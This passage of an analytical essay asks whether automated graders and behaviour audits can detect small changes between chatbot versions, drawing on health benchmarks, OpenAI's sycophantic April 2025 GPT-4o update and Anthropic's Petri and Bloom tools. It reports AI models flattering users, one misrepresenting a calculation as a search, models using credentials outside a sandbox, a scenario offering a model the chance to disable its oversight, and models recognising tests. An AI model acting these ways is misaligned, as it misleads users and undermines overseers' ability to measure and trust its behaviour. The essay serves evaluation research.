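The leniency had also largely disappeared. Best-practice ratings made up 28% of GPT-4o's ratings and 31% of the clinicians'. But depending on the model, the judges caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that a majority of clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

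It's hard to say why the judge improved, since the rubric, the conversations and the clinicians' training had all changed. The clinicians also worked for the company that built the test and got feedback after every 30 conversations, which probably made them agree more than outsiders would.

### Agreeing on conversations and comparing versions

The simulated users in the second round ranged from people with no suicidal thoughts to people in immediate danger. A judge and a clinician can agree about cases this different and still disagree about whether version B asks about suicidal thoughts slightly more often than version A.

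Agreement also depended on the chatbot. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the majority rating of 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. The intervals don't overlap, although each figure comes from only 30 conversations. GPT-4o's conversations may have been easier to rate, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about them. In practice sessions, the clinicians had been less consistent when rating chatbots with longer, more complex answers. If an update makes a chatbot's answers longer, the judge's errors could therefore change along with the chatbot's behaviour.

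Chance is a problem too. Suppose an update reduces the share of harmful ratings on one dimension from 20% to 16%. With the recommended 200 conversations per version, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 200) = 0.038

That is 3.8 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take about 1,450 conversations per version if they were independent. Belli and colleagues estimate that a standard evaluation costs about $220, so 1,450 conversations would cost roughly $1,600 per version. Most developers could afford that, but more conversations wouldn't show whether the judge's errors had changed.

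Nobody appears to have tested VERA-MH on a small, known difference between two versions of a chatbot. The second round compared the judge with clinicians one conversation at a time. Belli and colleagues scored four flagship models from different companies and said a study of the ratings' stability was still to come. Researchers could run a fairly easy basic test by instructing a chatbot to leave out the crisis number in 5% of conversations and seeing whether its score fell.

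### When every answer gets full marks

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five language models and local clinicians had written the answers. Six other Rwandan clinicians rated 524 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two of them scored each answer and then discussed any scores more than a point apart. Five LLM judges scored the same answers.

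A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus did best and was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A weighted combination of judges was equivalent on five, but Williams and colleagues had chosen the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores that they used to test it.

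No judge was equivalent to the clinicians on potential for demographic bias. The clinicians found some bias, but nearly all the judges' scores were perfect. Williams and colleagues conclude that the judges can't recognise bias. Nobody checked the clinicians' ratings against an outside standard, but whoever was right, the judges' scores had almost no room to rise.

Suppose clinicians give unbiased answers a 5 and biased ones a 3, and an update reduces the share of biased answers from 10% to 2%. The clinicians' average score rises from 4.80 to 4.96. An automated judge that gives every answer a 5 has an average of 5.00 for both versions, and its average would still be 5.00 if the update had made the bias worse.

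Such a judge could still do well in validation. It would give the same score every time, and its average for the new version would differ from the clinicians' by only 0.04 points, well inside the 0.2-point margin in the Rwanda study. A judge could therefore pass as equivalent on a criterion where problems are rare without being able to detect any.

The judge that best matches clinicians' average scores may also be the wrong choice for comparing versions of a chatbot. GPT-5's harshness would cancel out if it applied equally to both versions, and its low scores leave more room to rise. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians, compared with 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. If an update made answers longer but no better, Claude's scores would probably rise more than the clinicians', even though Claude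 matched their average scores on more criteria than GPT-5 did.

### HealthBench and its harder successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. A criterion might require an answer to name a particular drug and dose, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it.

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' judgements on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for this check. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians between 55% and 75% of the time, the same range as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score was 0.709. The F1 for "met" combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly met criteria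 that it finds, and macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

According to OpenAI's analysis, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria, a much better result than any judge achieved in Rwanda. Williams and colleagues think the difference in rubrics may matter, because a yes-or-no question about a stated fact leaves less to interpretation than a five-point scale for medical consensus.

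Physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of the disagreement was about borderline answers. This is partly true by definition, because an answer only counts as borderline if physicians disagree about it. A slightly better version of a chatbot will mostly turn answers that just miss a criterion into answers that just meet it, and physicians' ratings are a weak check on a grader for those answers.

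For the later edition, *HealthBench Professional*, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) selected conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models, so that scores would not hit a ceiling as models improved. It contains 525 tasks from clinicians' work, and at least three physicians wrote and reviewed each rubric. However, some of the selected failures will have been due to chance, so even an unchanged model could score higher on a second attempt.

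### Planting a single clinical error

A harder test isn't necessarily more sensitive to change. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this by having a language model add one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, to each of a set of answers written by OpenAI's o3. The model did not see the rubric and left the rest of each answer unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care.

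The researchers then scored both answers with each benchmark's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error got the same score as the safe one. Each pair counted as 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the faulty answer scored higher, so an average of 0.5 is chance. HealthBench averaged 0.599, so the original won about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was close to chance. Farrow and colleagues think one reason is that it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

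Physicians can list the facts a good answer needs but can't anticipate every mistake a chatbot might add. Wrong doses and numerical cut-offs were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. For six of the 13 types of error, HealthBench's ranking of answers was no different from chance.

Comparing versions is easier in one respect, because small preferences add up over many answers. HealthBench's average score would fall clearly if a new version made one of the detectable errors in every answer, but if only one answer in 50 contained such an error, the score would fall a fiftieth as much, which would be easy to miss.

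Farrow and colleagues also tried searching for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally. This flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those claims were actually wrong.

Better rubrics only partly help automated graders distinguish similar answers. In a test on nearly identical answers, *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) found that rubrics reduced ties, but the better answer still won less than 40% of the time. Graders may also give too little weight to the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations while keeping the answers the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but did so in only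 17% of pairs for answers from Gemma and 32% for answers from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the reversals may have been faulty.

Larger improvements are easier to confirm. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored substantially higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on health tests including HealthBench Professional. Physicians who compared answers from different models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all, also preferred GPT-5.5 Instant to older models. This supports the direction of the change in the graders' scores, but it doesn't test whether graders can detect a difference that physicians would miss.

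### Cheap graders and divided clinicians

The practical case for automated graders is strong. In Rwanda, a clinician's evaluation of one answer cost $9.17, while the most expensive automated judge cost about 12 cents, so a developer can afford to repeat a whole comparison after changing the rubric. The judges were also consistent when Bentley and colleagues ran each VERA-MH judge five times on the same conversations, with an alpha between 0.92 and 0.98 across each judge's own runs.

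Clinicians aren't an ideal standard for grading health chatbots. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. They had a 90-minute training session first, but their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation for a single rating of 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale. They disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics.

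The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had an alpha of 0.15 pooled across the scales, far below the 0.77 in the VERA-MH study. VERA-MH's narrower questions and longer rater training probably explain some of the gap. Its clinicians also shared an employer, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches.

These psychiatrists also disagreed about what counts as good behaviour, and unlike uniform strictness, that disagreement doesn't cancel out when comparing versions. One gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist would see an update that added the reminder as a clear improvement, while the second would see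 little difference. VERA-MH's rubric, like the first psychiatrist's standard, rewards the reminder, so the chatbot's score would rise.

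## The GPT-4o update that passed its evaluations

Rubrics written by clinicians often miss errors that the clinicians didn't anticipate. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version did well in evaluations, and users in a trial liked it, though some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem. Within two days of the release, it was clear that the model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily.

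### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted to make the model's personality feel more intuitive but had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, in which the model first learns to imitate ideal responses and then goes through reinforcement learning that combines scores from several reward signals.

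The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal but 0.3 higher on the other signals. If the other signals have 10% of the weight, flattery lowers the total score by 0.15 (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3). Now suppose two changes each add 20 percentage points to that weight. With either change alone, the weight is 30% and flattery still lowers the score by 0.05, so a developer who tested each change separately would see no problem. With both, the weight is 50% and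 flattery raises the score by 0.05.

Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testing | Staff members' impressions after long use | Some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" |
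| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage by a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

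OpenAI released HH despite the testers' doubts, finishing the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained that the model was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### No test for sycophancy

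None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The offline evaluations did cover personality, but a flattering answer could easily get full marks on a test of whether a model seems friendly or supportive.

The episode is therefore not evidence that automated graders can't detect sycophancy, because nobody had used one to test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what a test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Adler also points out in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the model was disobeying OpenAI's own goals.

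Choosing the right test is harder, because an answer that calls a business plan excellent isn't sycophantic if the plan is excellent. Often the fault shows only when someone compares answers to different people. *Syco-bench* is a public benchmark with four tests:

- whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument
- whether its position moves towards the user's
- whether it prefers an idea when the user claims it as their own
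- whether it plays along with delusional statements

Models' results on the four tests correlate only weakly. This may be because sycophancy has several separate parts, or because some of the tests don't measure it well. Either way, a developer could add one sycophancy test and still miss an increase that another would have detected. Besides flattery, OpenAI listed fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the April update's faults.

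### Why the A/B test favoured the update

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward flattery, that preference affected both the training and the test. The same problem arises when developers train a model against a grader and then use that grader to measure progress, except that here the users were the grader.

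For example, suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of plain answers and 80% of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 25%. Approval rises from 70.5% to 72.5%. If the update also makes the answers less useful, and this lowers approval by one percentage point, the A/B test still shows a one-point gain.

The users in the trial may have perceived the change and liked the warmer tone, since nobody had asked them whether the praise was deserved. In terms of the version-difference formula, users' ratings were biased towards flattery, and the bias was larger for the new version because it flattered more.

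It's less clear why the public reaction was so different from the trial. Most people may still have liked the update, with the complaints coming from a vocal minority whose views an average would hide. Praise may also be pleasant at first but irritating when repeated, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it hadn't properly considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People could also compare responses after the release, and someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it only until they see others getting the same praise.

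### Whether experts were more sensitive than graders

The testers picked up something that the evaluations missed, but this doesn't show that expert impressions are more sensitive than automated graders, because the testers could object to anything about the model, while the evaluations covered a fixed list of qualities. A fair comparison would ask experts and a sycophancy grader to judge the same pairs of answers, and OpenAI didn't do that.

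We also don't know how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine. If ten people try each new version and each has a 20% chance of disliking a harmless one, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so a complaint from "some testers" would mean very little. If each person's chance were 2%, the figure would be 18%, and a complaint would deserve much more attention. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by then, but it hasn't published what testers thought of the others.

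The testers' opinion of the previous update would be especially useful. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. If the testers had approved GG without complaint, they had missed a smaller change of the same kind. Comparing each version only with the last one can also miss a gradual change, because several small increases can add up without any of them looking alarming.

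Ordinary users' memories are even less reliable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who remembered the April release as objective and thought the model became too agreeable after May. The user may have been thinking of a different April version, but that confusion is also a problem for anyone relying on memories of a model that changes but keeps the same name.

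### Whether the testers could name the problem

OpenAI's account suggests that experts can notice a change without being able to identify it. The company said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

In the newspaper's account, by contrast, at least some of the testers knew what was wrong. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off. The reporters describe HH as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

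The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so people could have raised it on Slack without recording it as a test result. Complaints about tone may also have been about sycophancy, since flattery is largely a matter of tone. The employees were speaking months later, after the fault had become widely known as sycophancy, and that could have sharpened their memories, but a dedicated Slack channel is a fairly specific thing to remember.

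The evidence that experts could sense the fault but not name it is therefore weak. The experts lacked a measurement to set against the A/B results. They could have got a rough one quickly by giving both versions the same 100 prompts and asking people which answer in each pair flattered the user more. If people chose the new version's answer in 70 pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

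Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the testers should be able to block a release until someone persuades them to approve it. He thought a company should at least find out why a model feels wrong before launching it. That is sensible even if many of the testers' worries are false alarms, because a short investigation does much less harm than a bad release.

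### Later measurements of sycophancy

OpenAI hasn't published a sycophancy score for HH, and apparently nobody outside the company has either. HH was public for only a few days. If OpenAI kept a copy, it could still run HH and GG through its newer tests to see whether those tests would have caught the change.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains the closest published comparison. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and could provoke a bad response. The version of GPT-4o then in use scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

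These differences are large, so OpenAI's sycophancy scale clearly left room to measure change. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the published results, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader overlooks. The system card reports that people agreed with its grader for factual errors 75% of the time but gives no such figure for sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the worry that training against obvious flattery teaches models a subtler kind that users don't notice.

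*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users immediately complained GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. Coldness isn't the opposite of sycophancy, but the complaints make it unlikely that the models differed only in the grader's scores.

An outside study also suggests that an LLM judge would have detected a change as obvious as April's. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read whole conversations and rated them from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement. Chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher on both than any other model. The study found no substantial upward trend across models over time, but a version available for only a few days would hardly affect one. A written instruction may also produce cruder flattery than training does.

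OpenAI soon made a subtler change, giving GPT-5 a "warmer and friendlier" style with touches such as "Good question", and announced that its new internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, gave no figures, so "no rise" could mean that the test was too small to detect one. If 5% of answers were sycophantic before the change and 7% after it, a test with 500 separate prompts per version would miss the increase about three times in four.

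### Looking for faults that nobody has listed

After the April release, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try new versions early. By October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* was using LLM judges to compare two versions of the same model on new test sets, including one for emotional reliance.

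Mowshowitz wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. That would have covered sycophancy, which the Model Spec already discouraged. But a model can improve on a new test while getting worse in ways the test doesn't measure. *FIGS* (2026) found that instructing models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy but made cold or paternalistic answers more common, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that less sycophantic models were also less willing to revise their answers when given other information.

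OpenAI has since tried a method that doesn't require a complete list of faults. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit then searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and LLM judges count the known kinds. When OpenAI applied the method to past releases, the audit found the one new kind of misbehaviour that had appeared in them, which was a GPT-5 model using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

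Sycophancy as common as HH's would have appeared many times in a replay like this, but the audit would have detected it only if its criteria counted flattery as a fault. The method replaces only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a flattering model influence each other over several turns.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested forecasts for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. For those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. None of the 20 was called sycophancy, and the closest was probably emotional reliance. For GPT-5.4, the replays forecast that emotional reliance would fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 cases per 100,000 answers, but after the release the same grader found 32.1.

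## Automated behaviour audits across model versions

Anthropic's broadest test of a new Claude model uses invented conversations, unlike OpenAI's replays, which start from real ones. One language model plays the user, the model under test responds, and another model does the scoring. This lets Anthropic test situations that rarely arise in ordinary use, such as a chance to switch off a monitoring system. But a score difference between two versions can come from the scenarios, the simulated user or the scoring model, as well as from the versions themselves.

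### From a scenario to a score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source auditing tool that works from seed instructions, which are short descriptions of a situation. One seed tells the tool to pose as a hospital administrator and leave the model a settings file with which it could disable its own oversight. An audit has four steps:

1. An auditor model reads the seed and writes the target model's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any software tools the target uses.
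2. The target model responds. If the conversation goes nowhere, the auditor can rewind it and try something else.
3. A judge model picks out the important passages of the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. The program averages each dimension over all the seeds.

The averages depend heavily on the mix of seeds, because most seeds aren't designed to bring out the particular behaviour being scored. Suppose 10 of 111 seeds tempt the model to deceive someone, and a new version's average deception score on those ten rises from 2 to 5. If the scores on the other seeds stay the same, the overall average rises by only 0.27. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, but considers comparisons between models generally informative.

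In the first release, five models each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 2,775 scores for every model tested. All the scores came from the same 111 seeds, so they are weaker evidence than 2,775 independent scores would be. GPT-5 also rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, which would bias a comparison of an OpenAI model with a Claude model.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic's own audit has grown much larger than the public one. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

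Petri searches widely for problems, while a companion tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models interpret the description, invent scenarios, hold the conversations and score them. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

A cut-off like this can exaggerate small shifts in the judge's scoring. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations score 7 or more and another 8 score exactly 6. If the judge scores every conversation with the new version one point higher, the elicitation rate rises from 10% to 18%, although the behaviour hasn't changed.

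### Checking Bloom against people and altered models

For *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 language models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Anthropic reports 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for gpt-oss-120b. The last figure is surprising because gpt-oss-120b was the stronger and more reliable grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. It may have done poorly here partly because Bloom's developers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that Claude models made.

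Forty transcripts leave the 0.86 fairly uncertain. The usual way to get an interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.29 and the standard error is 1/√37, or 0.164. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.97 to 1.62, which converts back to correlations of roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Opus 4.1 was also the best of 11 judges, and the best of several noisy results is usually a little flattering.

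Even an exact correlation of 0.86 would reveal little about small differences between versions, because the transcripts, like VERA-MH's conversations, varied widely. They covered 12 behaviours and the full range of severity. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 3, half the transcripts come from a new version, and the judge scores those 0.3 points too high, the error adds about 0.02 to a variance of 9 and lowers the correlation from 0.860 to 0.859. Nobody would notice that drop in a validation study, but the scoring error would create a false difference of 0.3 points between the versions.

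Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on Claude models they had instructed to adopt ten odd habits, one at a time, such as flattering the user or treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. The judge couldn't see the instruction. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits, often by a wide margin. For defending objects, the elicitation rate was near zero in the ordinary model and about 70% in the instructed one.

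The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The score was probably accurate, and the instruction had made little difference to the model's behaviour.

This is decent evidence that Bloom detects large changes. But the altered models had received the same description of the habit that Bloom used to test for it, so their behaviour was likely to match the judge's definition. An ordinary update might make a model more flattering in a way the description doesn't cover.

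The simulated user can matter as much as the judge. One habit was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point when GPT-5 simulated the user, compared with about six when other models did, even though the same judge scored every conversation. A grader can therefore score every transcript correctly and still miss a change if the conversations don't bring it out.

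Settings also affected the order of models that were close together. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when asked to judge neutrally, then repeated the test with different amounts of evaluator reasoning. The rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's W of 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings), but Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model throughout.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset, is closer to a real update than a written instruction is. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned small models on data meant to instil traits such as sycophancy, and an LLM judge scored the traits from 0 to 100. Human evaluators mostly agreed with the judge. Changes in its scores also closely followed changes in the models' internal activity along a direction associated with each trait. This correlation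 is useful support for the scores, but it is not fully independent because the researchers had used the judge to select the answers that defined each direction.

### Opposite changes behind a small average

A small average change can hide changes that anyone could see. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to an older and a newer version of each of two small models, sampling ten answers to each question. Scoring used an answer key, so a grader's bias couldn't affect the results. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

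Cacioli used the reliable change index from clinical psychology to find out which questions had changed. The index works like the smallest detectable change. Under the published thresholds, a question counts as changed if the new version gave at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten.

Qwen improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254. These changes mostly offset each other, leaving a net gain of 2.8 points. Among the changed questions, the median change was 0.9, equivalent to going from one correct answer in ten to all ten. Qwen 3 did worse on law but better in the other three subjects, and Llama 3.1 did worse on physics. The Llama counts are less reliable because the paper's figures imply two different totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591.

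Some of the changes will be noise. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in a pair, which is too small for questions of medium difficulty. If both versions get a question right half the time and each answers it ten times, their numbers of correct answers will differ by two or more about 50% of the time. But they would almost never differ by nine, so Qwen's largest changes must be real.

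Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found that Qwen's 254 declines were below the upper limit of 299 expected by chance. The declines could still be real. The limit would also be about 299 if each of the 560 changes were equally likely to be a decline or an improvement, so the test seems to show only that declines weren't unusually common compared with improvements.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similarly mixed results in safety tests. In multi-turn conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. An average over all topics could have shown almost no change.

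This suggests that human raters could use their limited time better by comparing the two versions on the scenarios where the grader's scores changed most, rather than rating a random sample. Developers would need to run those scenarios again first, because the largest observed changes tend to include the largest errors. They would also need more than one answer per scenario from each version. When Cacioli took one answer per question from each Llama version, the comparison missed 42% of the questions classed as changed using ten samples.

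### Counting rare behaviour

Audits often look for rare behaviour, and measuring a small change in it takes a great many scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model's actions. Over more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. If each model had run exactly 1,800 scenarios, that would be about 56 cases for Mythos 5.2 and 59 for Opus 5.5.

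For two rates p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level takes about this many scenarios per version:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 3.3% and 3.1%, the two variances add to 0.062 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is roughly 121,500. With 1,800 scenarios per version, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. The rate would have had to fall from 3.3% to about 1.8% for the test to detect the change reliably. By contrast, Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, a difference that about 100 scenarios per version would be enough to detect.

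Running both versions on the same scenarios can greatly reduce the number needed. If their behaviour differs in only 1% of scenarios, detecting the 0.2-point change takes about 20,000 scenarios instead of 121,500. That is still more than ten times as many as in the sandbox test.

These calculations assume that every verdict is correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's errors into the estimate instead, using its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean cases it flags. In the simplest version,

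true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For rare behaviour, the false positive rate matters most. If 3% of conversations contain the behaviour, a judge that catches all of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gets about a quarter of its flags wrong. If the false positive rate rose to 1.2% for the new version, the flagged rate would go up by about 0.2 points, as much as the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. People would have to check about 43,000 conversations without the behaviour from each version to detect that change in the judge.

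### Correcting a grader with human ratings

Developers can also correct a grader's average directly. The grader scores a large number of answers, N, and people rate a smaller random sample, n. The average gap between the human and grader scores on the small sample is an estimate of the grader's bias, so developers add it to the grader's overall average:

corrected mean = mean(grader, N answers) + mean(human − grader, n answers)

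If N is much larger than n, the variance of the result for each version is approximately

Var(grader)/N + Var(human − grader)/n

With tens of thousands of graded answers, the first term almost disappears. The second depends on how well the grader predicts individual human ratings.

Suppose the gaps between human and grader scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 on a five-point scale, and people rate 200 answers from each version. The standard error for one version is 0.9/√200, or 0.064. The standard error of the difference between two versions is √2 times that, or 0.09. If the corrected difference is 0.1, its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.28, so the improvement remains unconfirmed. Having the grader score more answers wouldn't narrow this interval, because its width depends on the number of answers people rate.

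If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, an 80% chance of confirming a difference of 0.1 between versions would require 1,570 human ratings per version. Using the grader as well would reduce that by about a fifth, to about 1,270.

Developers need fewer human ratings when the grader's scores correlate more strongly with them. If developers rescale the scores to fit the human ratings as closely as possible, the remaining variance is (1 − r²) times the variance of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.44 cuts the number of human ratings needed by a fifth, and a correlation of 0.71 halves it. Bloom's correlation of 0.86 would cut it by almost three-quarters, but that figure comes from transcripts chosen to cover a wide range of behaviour. The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary sample of answers to similar prompts.

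Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the number of correct labels needed. A company that grades its best model with an older one may well face this limit.

The correction also assumes that the human ratings are right on average. Suppose version B really is 0.1 points better, the grader measures this perfectly, and people can't perceive it. The average human–grader gap is then 0.1 points lower for version B, and the correction removes the real improvement. The method therefore predicts well what a very large human panel would report, but it can't show that a grader has detected something such a panel would miss.

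### Models that recognise a test

A score can also change because a new version is better at recognising tests, even if its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more widely available twin, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

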